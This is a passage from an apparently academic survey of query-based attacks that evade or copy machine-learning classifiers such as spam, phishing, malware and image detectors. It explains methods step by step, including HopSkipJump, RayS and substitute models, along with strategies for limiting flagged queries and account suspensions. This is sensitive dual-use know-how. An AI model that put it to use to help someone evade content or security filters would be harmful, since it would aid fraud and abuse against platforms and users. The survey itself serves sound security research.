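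5. Work out the sign, and continue with the next layer once the current one is complete.

An evader also uses binary search to find boundary points, but only to get close to the target. The extra work begins with the tilts, and each tilt requires a separate measurement for every feature.

Carlini and colleagues presented a version of this attack in 2025 and argued that it takes polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that it doesn't always. Some neurons in trained networks are active for almost every input, so the attacker rarely sees the bends they cause. Ignoring even one of them leads to errors that can stop the attack, and the number of queries needed to see one switch off can grow exponentially with the network's depth. They instead recover the effect of such a neuron from bends in the next layer. The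 copy then matches the original as long as the neuron stays active.

Two papers from 2026 made the attack more practical. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) sped up the grouping of bends, which cut the computing time by several orders of magnitude. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) introduced a method that determines the signs from bends already collected, with no extra queries. In a test with exact measurements and 50 bends per neuron, the new method got 506 of 510 signs right, compared with 337 for the older one.

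With this improvement, Ito and colleagues carried out the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep ReLU networks. The networks classified images of handwritten digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or rarely active. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5 to 100 percent of test inputs, but these inputs were random noise, so the figures don't directly measure agreement on real images.

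The networks with four hidden layers have only about 13,500 parameters, but copying each one took about 5 billion queries. With six hidden layers, it took over 100 billion. The attacker also had to know the network's layout and be able to submit arbitrary numbers as inputs. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that collecting the bends is still resource-intensive, and it accounts for nearly all of the queries.

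### Linear filters

The distinction between evading and copying is least useful for linear filters with continuous features. Jagielski and colleagues list Lowd and Meek's attack on linear filters as an example of functionally equivalent extraction, even though Lowd and Meek designed it for evasion.

Evasion and learning also take similar numbers of queries. With d = 100 features and L = 5, multi-line search needs at most 1,000 queries to evade a filter for one target. Learning the weights to within ε = 0.01 takes 2d·log(1/ε) queries, which is roughly the same number. This is only a rough comparison because the two tolerances measure different things, but it suggests that a spammer with several messages to disguise should copy the filter first, since an exact copy lets the spammer disguise every later message without further queries.

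The reverse isn't true, as the 10-query run showed. A successful evasion may reveal little about the weights. The evader can also skip distinctions that a copier has to make. If two features reduce the score by almost the same amount for their cost, an evader can use either without finding out which is better.

With yes-or-no features, exact learning can take exponentially many queries, but evasion by Lowd and Meek's swapping method needs only polynomially many if all feature changes are weighted equally.

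### Attacks through a substitute model

Some attackers copy a classifier only to evade it. They query the target, train a substitute model on its answers, and use the substitute to find inputs that pass. They know all the substitute's parameters and can query it as often as they like. They then send the inputs they find to the target and hope they pass there too. Researchers say that inputs that pass both models transfer. Graham-Cumming used a second spam filter this way in 2004.

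Jagielski and colleagues cite an attack by Papernot and colleagues as the standard example for neural networks. They class it as extraction for fidelity, using active learning and only labels, so a single attack involves evasion, active learning and extraction. In *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, Sethi and Kantardzic mention Papernot and colleagues' finding that evasive inputs also transfer between different families of classifier, so the substitute doesn't have to be the same kind of model as the target.

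The attacker's goal is still evasion, and this affects which copy is best. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a higher-fidelity copy helps because more of the inputs that evade it also evade the original. But they add that this attacker cares about agreement on altered inputs rather than ordinary data. A copy of a spam filter could therefore match the original poorly on everyday mail and still help the attacker find altered messages that get through.

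A substitute also gives no guarantee about cost. The lowest-cost input that evades the substitute may not evade the target, and the attacker then has to alter it further or try another. Even if it does, a lower-cost one may exist, and the attacker has no lower bound on the MAC to compare it with. Finding such a bound would require querying the target around x^A again.

### Attackers who need thousands of inputs

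Near-optimal evasion finds one input, but a spam message sent a million times is easy to block. Sethi and Kantardzic studied an attacker who wants a large and varied set of inputs that pass. Their attacker knows the features and their ranges, can make up to 1,000 queries, and sees only whether each input passes. The attacker must then use this information to produce 2,000 attack inputs without first testing them on the target.

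One of the two methods compared, the Anchor Points attack, doesn't model the classifier's decision boundary. It starts with one input that passes the classifier, adds random noise to it, and keeps the result if that passes too. It repeats this with inputs chosen at random from those it has kept, adding more noise when more of its queries pass. To produce an attack input, it picks two of the kept inputs, adds a little noise to each, and takes a random weighted average. If the set of passing inputs is convex, a weighted average of two passing inputs also passes, so only the noise can cause a failure.

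The Reverse Engineering attack first builds a rough copy of the target classifier, using a method adapted from active learning. It picks one flagged and one passed input, then takes a random step from their midpoint, at right angles to the line joining them. Querying points chosen this way gives labels near the boundary and spread out along it. The attacker trains a linear classifier on these labels and uses it to check candidate attack inputs without querying the target, which makes it safer to add more noise and produce more varied inputs.

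Sethi and Kantardzic tested both attacks on ten datasets. Three came from security (spam, network intrusions, and telling people from bots by their mouse movements), and the other seven were standard datasets from other fields. The defender used a linear classifier. In the table, "queries passed" is the share of the Anchor Points attack's 1,000 exploratory queries that got past the defender. Accuracy for both the defender and the copy is measured on the original data.

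| Dataset | Defender's accuracy | Queries passed | Anchor Points evasion rate | Copy's accuracy | Reverse Engineering evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98% | 63% | 96% | 92% | 93% |
| Credit | 79% | 71% | 98% | 71% | 80% |
| Cancer | 97% | 99% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Qsar (chemistry) | 87% | 99% | 99% | 42% | 99% |
| Sonar | 88% | 98% | 99% | 61% | 98% |
| Theorem | 72% | 67% | 97% | 57% | 87% |
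| Diabetes | 78% | 50% | 98% | 71% | 95% |
| Spambase | 91% | 50% | 93% | 59% | 71% |
| KDD99 (intrusions) | 99% | 91% | 99% | 55% | 93% |
| CAPTCHA (bots) | 100% | 92% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

On average, 97.7 percent of the inputs from the Anchor Points attack evaded detection, as did 91.2 percent of those from the Reverse Engineering attack. On the KDD99 dataset, the copy of the classifier was only 55 percent accurate, but 93 percent of the attack inputs evaded detection. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that partial reverse engineering is enough for evasion.

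KDD99 is weak evidence that evasion can succeed with an inaccurate copy of the classifier, because 91 percent of the exploratory queries in the other attack passed without any copy. On Qsar, where the copy was even less accurate, 99 percent passed. The diabetes data are better evidence, because only half of the exploratory queries passed, but the Reverse Engineering attack succeeded 95 percent of the time with a copy that was 71 percent accurate.

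The copy's simplicity mattered more when the defender used a non-linear classifier. Against decision trees, the average evasion rate over the ten datasets fell to about 83 percent for Anchor Points and 62 percent for Reverse Engineering. On the spam data, the rates were only 8 and 11 percent. The tree relied on a few features, while the attacks spread their changes over all the features. *'Security Theater'* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2018) suggests that decision trees may be more resistant to such attacks, but an attacker who worked out which features mattered might do much better.

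On the three datasets where the Reverse Engineering attack had done worst against the linear classifier, more queries raised its evasion rate until it levelled off at around 85 percent after about 1,500 queries. Both attacks also worked against Google's Cloud Prediction API, a commercial service whose model type was secret. With 1,000 queries for each of the three security datasets, at least 97 percent of the attack inputs evaded detection.

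The main benefit of the copy was that it produced more varied attack inputs. Sethi and Kantardzic simulated a defender who records the first 2,000 attack inputs and then blocks anything close to them. This stopped an average of 45 percent of further inputs from the Anchor Points attack, but on eight of the ten datasets it stopped none from the Reverse Engineering attack. An attacker who expects such blocking therefore has a reason to learn more about the boundary than a single evasion requires.

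However, neither attack has a target instance or a cost function. Any input that passes counts as a success, even a random combination of feature values that would be no use to a spammer or an intruder. The evasion rates measure how easily an attacker can find many points that the classifier passes, but not how many of them would still work as attacks.

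## What real attackers can query and see

The attackers in the earlier sections could submit any point in feature space and immediately get a correct answer at no charge. The answer gave only the class the classifier assigned to that point. Real systems differ from this in various ways, some of which help the attacker.

### Scores and labels

The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, divides query attacks by what the system returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees how confident the classifier is. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the class (label-only feedback). *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, adds an intermediate case called top-k feedback, in which the system returns scores only for the few most likely classes. Many commercial services have thousands of classes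 and return scores this way.

Scores make a linear filter much easier to evade, because the method of Tramèr and colleagues uses them to recover all the weights with one more query than the number of features. The filter with weights (4, 1) therefore takes three queries, whereas the 10-query search using only labels didn't even determine the sign of the second weight.

The gain is larger with yes-or-no features. Adding one word to a message rarely changes the class, which is why Lowd and Meek's attacker needed thousands of queries. But it always changes the score by exactly the word's weight. An attacker who knows the weights and wants to make as few changes as possible makes the ones that lower the score most.

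Scores also help against neural networks. In the comparison by Suya and colleagues, the best attack using full scores succeeded almost every time with 10,000 queries, while the best label-only attack succeeded 20 percent of the time. They found only one published attack designed for top-k feedback, where the attacker sees scores for only the k most likely classes, so they built another. Their attack beat the existing one but mostly did worse than a label-only attack, which had less information. Since an attacker can always ignore the scores, this result reflects how little researchers have studied top-k feedback more than it reflects the value of the scores. Top-k feedback is not a separate case for a detector with two classes, because the probability of one class determines the other.

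In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) doubt that any security system would give its users confidence scores. But services that sell detection to other businesses may provide something similar. The researchers tested a commercial detector of sexual images that rates each image from 1 to 5.

Prior knowledge can replace many queries. Suya and colleagues gave an attacker the target's full scores and four substitute models that other people had trained. The attacker made inputs that evaded the substitutes, tried them on the target, and ran a query attack only for those that failed. This reduced the average number of queries from 2,317 to 117, and every attack still succeeded.

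### Late, unreliable or missing answers

A large platform may not respond to a query immediately. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including attacks by repeated querying, and few events reach the deep learning at the bottom. The output depends on several layers and comes after a delay.

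With delayed answers, the number of rounds matters more than the number of queries. The 10-query run tested four costs, and each choice of cost depended on the answers for the previous one. An attacker who sent all four corners for each cost at once would need up to 16 queries but only four rounds. If each answer took a day, the search would last four days instead of ten. That is still too slow for most phishing campaigns, which end within three days.

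Slow answers delay the random walk for a convex passed set far more, because each step starts from the result of the last. With 100 features, one walk takes about a million steps, or almost two years at one answer a minute.

Answers can also be wrong because they depend on more than the message. A system that also considers the sender's account or that day's traffic volume may flag a message that would otherwise have passed. In the 10-query run, one such error at cost 7.62 would have convinced the attacker that every evasion costs at least 7.62, although the true minimum is 6. The attacker can guard against this by repeating queries. If each answer is wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1 percent of the time, but this takes five times as many queries. Repetition helps only if the errors are independent, and an account with a bad reputation may get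 the same wrong answer all five times.

Some attackers get no answers from the classifier. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone who writes malware for a victim whose scanner they cannot reach. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly points out that operators don't design intrusion detectors for outsiders to query. Without answers, an attacker can't run any of the searches described so far and has to guess or rely on inputs that evade a substitute classifier.

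How well a substitute model works depends on the attacker's data. Most of the query-free attacks in the survey assume the attacker has data very similar to the target's training data. Suya and colleagues think a real attacker is more likely to have plenty of data that is only somewhat similar, and they found no attack designed for that situation.

At the other extreme, an attacker may have the detector on their own hardware, with its parameters encrypted inside a protected part of the processor. This attacker can't read the weights but can query as often as they like without the defender watching. They match the idealised attacker fairly well, except for the inputs.

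### Emails and programs instead of feature vectors

Real attackers submit an email, a program or a transaction, and the detector computes its features, whereas in the theory they choose the feature values directly. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects the problem space. A feature mapping φ turns each object z into a vector φ(z). An attacker who has found a promising vector must then build an object that produces it, which is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. Several programs can share one vector, but many vectors correspond to no program, so the problem may have no exact solution.

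Changing one feature of a program often changes others. To add a call to a system function, for example, the attacker must also supply valid parameters and import whatever the function depends on. If the original vector is x and the intended change is δ, the new program's vector is x + δ + η, where η stands for the side effects. These side effects can make the program look more or less suspicious, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

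This undermines the corner test, which requires queries that change only one feature. The attacker may be unable to build any program at a corner. Binary search also becomes difficult, because a program can't contain half a function call. Images have a mild form of the same problem, because an ordinary image file records each colour value in steps of 1/255. Debenedetti and colleagues found that published attacks search for the boundary in much finer steps.

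Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that an altered object has to meet:

- Available transformations. The attacker needs a way to make the change automatically. Adding code to a program, for example, is safer than removing it.
- Preserved semantics. The object still has to do its job. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so attackers have to rely on tests. In one earlier attack on Android malware detectors, many of the altered apps failed, possibly because the changes had broken them.
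- Plausibility. The object should look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing. The change has to survive any cleaning that the defender does first. Another early attack added entries to an app's list of permissions, which a defender can undo by ignoring permissions that the app never uses.

They prove that an evasive object can exist only if an evasive vector meets the corresponding constraints in feature space. So a defender who shows that no vector below a certain cost evades detection has also ruled out every real evasive object below that cost. An evasive vector that meets the constraints guarantees an evasive object if the attacker can produce every permitted change of features exactly, without side effects. That is roughly true of images, where an attacker can alter each pixel separately, but rarely true of software. Otherwise, a low-cost evasive vector may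 not match any object an attacker can build.

These constraints did not protect the Android malware detectors that Pierazzi and colleagues attacked. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and a linear classifier, DREBIN, whose yes-or-no features record details such as permissions and web addresses. They also attacked a hardened version with more evenly spread weights, which forces an attacker to change more features. Their method added working code from harmless apps, left the malicious code unchanged, and evaded both classifiers in a few minutes per app. But the attacker knew the classifier's weights, so the study shows that suitable apps exist and are easy to build, not how many queries it would take to find them.

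An attacker who relies on queries can avoid the inverse problem altogether. *PAD* (2023) notes that such attackers edit the malware directly, submit it, and observe the result. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an attack of this kind on detectors of malicious PDF files, in which Xu and colleagues made random edits and bred further variants from the more successful ones. The presence of font objects, which is unrelated to whether a file is malicious, turned out to have a large effect on the classifier's decision. Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo, in *Adversarial Attacks on Phishing Webpage Detectors via Heuristic Search Techniques*, similarly search through edits to phishing pages that keep the pages' appearance and function intact.

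These attackers don't need to know the features, but they lose the guarantee of near-optimality, because its proofs depend on controlling where each query lands in feature space. A search through edits may stop at an input whose cost is far above the minimum, and the attacker would have no way to tell.

Plausibility is the constraint that software can't easily check. Yuan, Hao and colleagues measured it in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) by showing 235 people a mixture of genuine and phishing pages. Some of the altered phishing pages had evaded a detector that normally caught 98 percent of phishing. Participants recognised 83 to 87 percent of the phishing pages with added typing errors. When the alteration was a row of small images at the bottom, they recognised 58 percent of short pages but only 27 percent of longer pages where they had to scroll to see the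 images. They knew the study was about phishing, so ordinary users would probably do worse. Both alterations got past the detector, but a phisher should assign the typing errors a much higher adversarial cost.

### What a query costs

Most research counts all queries equally. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none measured the attacker's own labour.

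For an attacker who queries a detector, the answer itself affects the price. A social media user can upload hundreds of holiday photos without anyone objecting, but a few forbidden ones can get the account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore split the cost of an attack in two:

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number the detector flags, c₀ is the basic price of any query, and c_flagged is the extra price of a flagged query.

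Debenedetti and colleagues counted the flagged queries in existing label-only attacks on an image classifier, where a query was flagged if the classifier assigned it the image's original class. At least half of the queries in every attack were flagged. The attacks that used the fewest queries also had the fewest flagged, so ranking them by either count gave the same order. The order changed when the researchers redesigned the attacks to avoid flagged queries.

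Many attacks repeatedly measure the distance to the decision boundary along a line between a passed input and the flagged target. Binary search locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length in about 10 queries, and the detector flags about half of them. Moving from the passed input towards the target in steps of a thousandth can take up to 1,000 queries, but the detector flags only the last one. An attacker willing to accept two flagged queries can take steps of about a thirtieth until one is flagged, then go back one step and continue in steps of a thousandth, which takes at most about 63 queries. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only one or two eggs to break.

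The table shows the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a fixed straight-line distance from the original image. The redesigned versions use the single-flag search. Their figures are approximate because most are calculated from reported ratios.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Flagged after redesign | Passed after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 610 | 1.1 million |
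| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 840 | 520,000 |
| Boundary | 4,555 | 3,843 | No redesign | No redesign |
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 686 | 1.7 million |

OPT, the least efficient attack by the usual count, moves to second place and beats the original HopSkipJump. It benefits most from the new search because it spends nearly all its queries measuring distances. The Boundary attack only checks which side of the boundary individual points lie on, and there is no obvious way to do that with fewer flagged queries.

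Whether it is worth sending a million passed queries to avoid a few hundred flagged ones depends on the platform. When Debenedetti and colleagues wrote, Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but users could put 1,000 photos in one album. They guess from such rules that a flagged query is 1,000 to 10,000 times as bad for the attacker as a passed one. By the figures in the table, the redesigned HopSkipJump is better than the original only if this ratio is above roughly 3,300, which is within their range. They conclude that attacks of this type may not be worthwhile against real systems. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) also criticises the redesigned attacks for sending millions of passed queries as if these had no downside, and argues for attacks that minimise the combined burden of passed and flagged queries.

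The result is clearer for RayS, an attack that limits the largest change to any pixel. The original needed 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged and 84 passed. The redesign cut the flagged queries to 103 but roughly tripled the passed ones. A version with the two-stage search and a rule for stopping early used fewer queries of both kinds than the original.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried RayS on the commercial image detector, using 200 images and counting a rating of 4 or 5 as flagged. The attack used only whether each image was flagged. To get an image through with no colour value changed by more than 32/255, the original attack took 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. The redesigned attack took 311, of which 79 were flagged. The changes were noticeable but left the images recognisably sexual. If each account lasted seven violations, as under Meta's rules, the attacker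 would need 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the redesigned one. These account numbers are estimates, because the service they tested charged the same for every query and was intended to receive such images.

This was one of the larger tests on a live system. Earlier attacks on commercial services had used three to five images each because of the expense. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks are less effective against cloud services than the research suggests. Studies commonly report success rates above 95 percent with fewer than 1,000 queries. The paper attributes the difference to several widespread mistakes in how researchers test attacks.

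Even the lower counts may be too high. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, who can then limit the attacker's rate, block their address, or have a person review the account. Attackers who can see scores have the same problem. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that score-based attacks typically start at the flagged target and follow the score downwards, so the detector flags practically every query until the attack succeeds.

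Near-optimal evasion fares badly when flagged queries are counted. Multi-line search uses flagged queries to establish its lower bound on the minimal adversarial cost (MAC), normally at least one for each direction. In the 10-query run, the filter flagged eight. With 100 features there are 200 directions, so the attacker would use up at least 29 accounts at seven violations each. Moving cautiously from an input that the filter passes finds an evasive input with far fewer flagged queries, but it doesn't show how close that input's cost is to the MAC. An attacker who loses accounts over flagged queries therefore has good reason to settle for an input that works.

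### What attackers are known to do

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, for attacks that used adversarial examples or gradients, and found none. An attacker with access to a model can use gradients to calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output. The researchers then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing. In July 2022, the company's detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, though NIST gives the number as 4,600. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data.

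They examined 100 of the others in detail. Yuan and colleagues reproduce the count of the tricks found, and a single page could use several. The most common were an altered style for the company's name (25 pages), a blurred logo (23) and cropping (20). Other tricks were leaving out the name or the logo, and stretching the logo. The attackers may not have intended all of these as evasion. Yuan and colleagues warn that only the attackers know their reasons, and that something else about a page may have confused the detector.

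Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, ran phishing detectors on 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023. They reviewed 6,000 of the misses by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. For the four detectors that rely on logos, simple visible changes such as a missing logo, a different colour or added text accounted for 35 to 76 percent of the misses. These changes include outdated logos, which accounted for up to 19 percent of a detector's misses. A criminal may use an old logo only because they copied an old page.

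The remaining missed pages had logos that looked much like the real ones. Many had similarity scores not far below the detection threshold, and Ji and colleagues suggest that some attackers may be making subtle changes on purpose. The scores are weak evidence for this, because every missed page scores below the threshold and a fairly good copy will naturally score close to it. The researchers had also retrained the detectors, so the phishers could not have queried those versions.

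Attacks on face recognition have been equally simple. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people. Many were attempts to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, prosecutors said a man in New Jersey had worn wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

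More sophisticated examples usually come from researchers. NIST mentions a test in which researchers trained a copy of the company Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned to get past the original, but it classes this as a demonstration, not an attack in the wild. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from the same public catalogue that NIST uses. In some, academics had attacked production systems without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real criminal's aims. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade an intrusion detector in a real attack.

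None of this rules out querying. The attacks on linear and convex classifiers in the earlier sections don't use gradients either, and a phisher may have tried several other versions of a page before blurring the logo, which the finished page wouldn't show. Apruzzese and colleagues report that people from industry at a 2022 seminar summed up their experience as "Real attackers guess". Attackers who check whether each guess worked are making membership queries, though without a systematic plan. Incident reports also mostly cover attacks that somebody noticed, and Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

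A public contest in 2021 gives some idea of what attackers can achieve by guessing with feedback. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so an attacker who cared more about speed than the number of queries might have preferred the third-placed team's approach.

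### The case for assuming the worst

Criminals may get by with blurred logos, but NIST considers attackers with perfect knowledge or unlimited queries useful for testing how vulnerable a system is in the worst case and whether a proposed defence works. Researchers have often published defences that held up against weak attacks but that others then broke with stronger ones. Pierazzi and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle to justify giving their attacker perfect knowledge.

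Attackers' methods also depend on what works today. A phisher has no reason to run an elaborate search while cropping a logo is enough, so the absence of such searches doesn't show that they would fail. If defenders blocked the simple tricks, attackers would have reason to use the next easiest attack. The Android study suggests that this could be easy too, taking a few minutes of computing per app for an attacker who knows the classifier.

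Apruzzese and colleagues reply that security is a matter of economics. Attackers choose the cheapest strategy that works, and defenders have limited budgets, so they should deal with the most likely threats first. A defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable, because most attackers are in that position. By this reasoning, a company that misses pages with blurred logos should fix that before it worries about gradient-based attacks.

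The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. A worst-case test is the right way to check a claim that a detector resists evasion, since one successful strategy refutes the claim. But it is a poor guide to which weakness criminals will exploit next, and the evidence from phishing is better for that.

A defender who relies on worst-case results also has to check what goal the theorem assumes for the attacker. The idealised attacker can query more freely than a real one but has a harder task. Under the ℓ2 cost, getting within 10 percent of the MAC can take exponentially many queries, but that doesn't protect against a phisher who will accept any page that gets past the filter and still fools enough people. Real attackers may also have substitute models or years of experience with similar filters, which the theorem doesn't account for.

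## Searching neural networks with labels only

The methods for linear and convex-inducing classifiers don't carry over to neural networks, because the inputs a network flags or passes generally don't form a convex set. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, gave this as a reason for developing a new kind of attack. They wrote that no effective label-only attack yet existed for networks trained on large collections of natural photographs.

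Most of the later attacks also target image classifiers. The features are the colour values of the pixels, usually scaled from 0 to 1, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. An image counts as flagged as long as the network assigns it to its original class. It passes an untargeted attack when the network assigns it to any other class, and a targeted attack only when the network assigns it to a class the attacker chose in advance. The cost function is usually the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance from the original image, where the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value.

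### Removing a watermark

Researchers in digital watermarking had already worked on the same problem. A watermark is a faint pattern that a publisher adds to an image, recording or film to prove where it came from. A detector, for example in a media player that enforces copyright, reports whether the pattern is present. An attacker with a marked image wants to find the smallest change that stops the detector from finding the mark. In *Fraternal Twins*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) show that this is the same optimisation problem as evasion, with "marked" in place of "flagged", and that researchers in the two fields had developed similar attacks without noticing each other's work.

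Watermarking researchers call some of these attacks sensitivity attacks, because the attacker measures how the detector responds to small changes. One of them, the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, needs only yes-or-no answers and no knowledge of the detector's decision function. The attacker first finds a point on the decision boundary by damaging the image until the mark disappears, for instance by turning more and more pixels grey. The detector's answers to small changes around that point then indicate how to follow the boundary towards the original image. Quiring and colleagues report that this finds the optimal solution if the boundary is convex, and that it has also worked well on watermarks with other boundaries. The attacks on neural networks follow much the same plan.

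### Measuring distance with labels

A small change to an image rarely changes its label, so a single label tells the attacker nothing about which way to go. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a quantity that usually changes gradually and that the attacker can measure from labels. Let v be a direction, written as a vector of length one. The boundary distance in that direction is

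g(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which the classifier passes x^A + r·v.

The attacker now looks for the direction with the smallest g(v). If the cost is the ℓ2 distance, this smallest value is the minimal adversarial cost (MAC).

To measure g(v), the attacker moves away from the target along v in equal steps until the classifier passes the input. The boundary lies within the last step, and binary search locates it as precisely as the attacker likes. If the attacker already knows the distance in a similar direction, they can start from there and move in or out by 1 percent at a time until the label changes.

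In the running example, the target is (5, 5) and the filter flags inputs when 4x₁ + x₂ is above 13. The boundary distance is 3 if the attacker only lowers feature 1, and 12 if they only lower feature 2. The shortest distance is 2.91, in the direction at right angles to the boundary, which lowers feature 1 four times as fast as feature 2. If the attacker only raises feature 1, the input never passes and the distance is infinite.

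A straight line from a target inside a convex flagged set leaves the set only once. A neural network's flagged set may not be convex, so the line may leave and re-enter it several times. The attacker's steps can then jump over a thin region of inputs that pass, and the binary search finds a crossing further out. The attacker still gets an input that passes, but it may not be the closest one in that direction.

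Trying directions at random works badly in high dimensions. If the boundary is flat and the input has D features, the distance to the boundary in a random direction is typically around √D times the shortest distance, or several hundred times for an image with 150,528 features. Half of all directions lead away from the boundary. The attacker therefore has to improve the direction step by step. In OPT, an attack by Cheng and colleagues, the attacker measures the distance in the current direction and in 20 slightly different ones, uses the differences to estimate roughly which way the distance falls, and turns the direction that way. OPT uses many queries because every measurement needs its own binary search.

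*Sign-OPT* (2019) replaces most of those binary searches with single queries. The attacker submits the input that lies in the new direction at the old distance. If the classifier flags it, the boundary is further away in that direction; otherwise it is closer. The attacker can choose the next direction knowing only whether g rises or falls, and using single queries cuts the total number by a factor of 5 to 10.

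### Following the boundary

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues came before OPT and doesn't measure distances to the decision boundary. It starts from an image that passes, such as random noise, and takes a random walk towards the original. Each step combines a random sideways move, which keeps the distance to the original the same, with a small move towards the original. If the new image still passes, the attacker keeps it. Otherwise, the attacker goes back and tries another step.

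The attacker adjusts the step sizes during the search. Close to a flat boundary, about half of all sideways moves should stay on the passed side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, and the attacker shortens them. In tests on three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack found changes about as small as those from attacks that can read all the network's parameters. But in an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, it needed over 120,000 queries per image.

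One reason is that the Boundary Attack learns nothing from the steps it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use flagged and passed answers alike to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. Each round of their attack has three steps:

1. Use binary search between the current passed image and the original to find a point very close to the boundary.
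2. Query a batch of points a tiny distance from it in random directions. Add up the directions that passed and subtract the ones that the classifier flagged. The result points roughly along the normal, into the passed region.
3. Move in that direction, halving the length of the move until the new image passes.

The next round begins with another binary search back towards the target. In the running example, suppose the attacker has reached the boundary at (2, 5), at a distance of 3 from the target. The normal points towards lower values of both features, mainly feature 1. Moving a distance of 3 along the normal leads to about (−0.91, 4.27), and the line from there back to the target crosses the boundary at about (2.09, 4.64). The distance to the target is now 2.93, compared with the minimum of 2.91.

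The estimate needs many random directions to be accurate. With two features, an attacker who tested only the four moves that raise or lower one feature would get the same answers for any boundary that slopes the same way, however steep it is, and the estimate would give both features equal weight. Chen and colleagues start with batches of 100 directions and increase the batch size as the search goes on.

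The table gives the median ℓ2 distance that each attack had reached on an ImageNet network after a given number of queries.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT, untargeted | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

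Targeted attacks are much harder because only one of the other 999 classes counts as a success. Chen and colleagues add that a targeted search starts from an arbitrary image of the chosen class and may get stuck in a poor local minimum. For a detector with two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. But the untargeted figures may still understate how hard it is to evade a detector, because an attack on a 1,000-class image classifier can succeed with any of 999 wrong classes.

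### Searching over signs

HopSkipJump also has a version for the ℓ∞ cost, which still relies on estimating the normal. A second family of attacks uses the fact that this cost depends only on the largest change to any one value, so an attacker can change every value by that amount without increasing the cost. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) therefore searches only directions in which every value moves up or down by the same amount. Each direction is a pattern of plus and minus signs and leads to a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. Chen and Gu chose the corners partly because attacks with full access to a network mostly end up there.

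The corner test for convex flagged sets also checks the corners of a ball, but the ℓ1 ball has only 2D corners. The ℓ∞ ball has 2^D, far too many to check, so RayS improves one pattern of signs by trial and error. It starts with all plus signs, flips some, and submits the new image at the best distance found so far. If the classifier flags the image, the attacker discards the new pattern after one query. If the image passes, binary search measures the new, shorter distance.

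Suppose the attacker in the running example lowers feature 1 and raises feature 2, and the input passes the filter when each has changed by 4. Flipping the sign of the change to feature 2, so that both features fall, gives (1, 1) at the same distance. The filter passes this input too, and the binary search then reduces the distance to 2.4, the smallest possible ℓ∞ distance.

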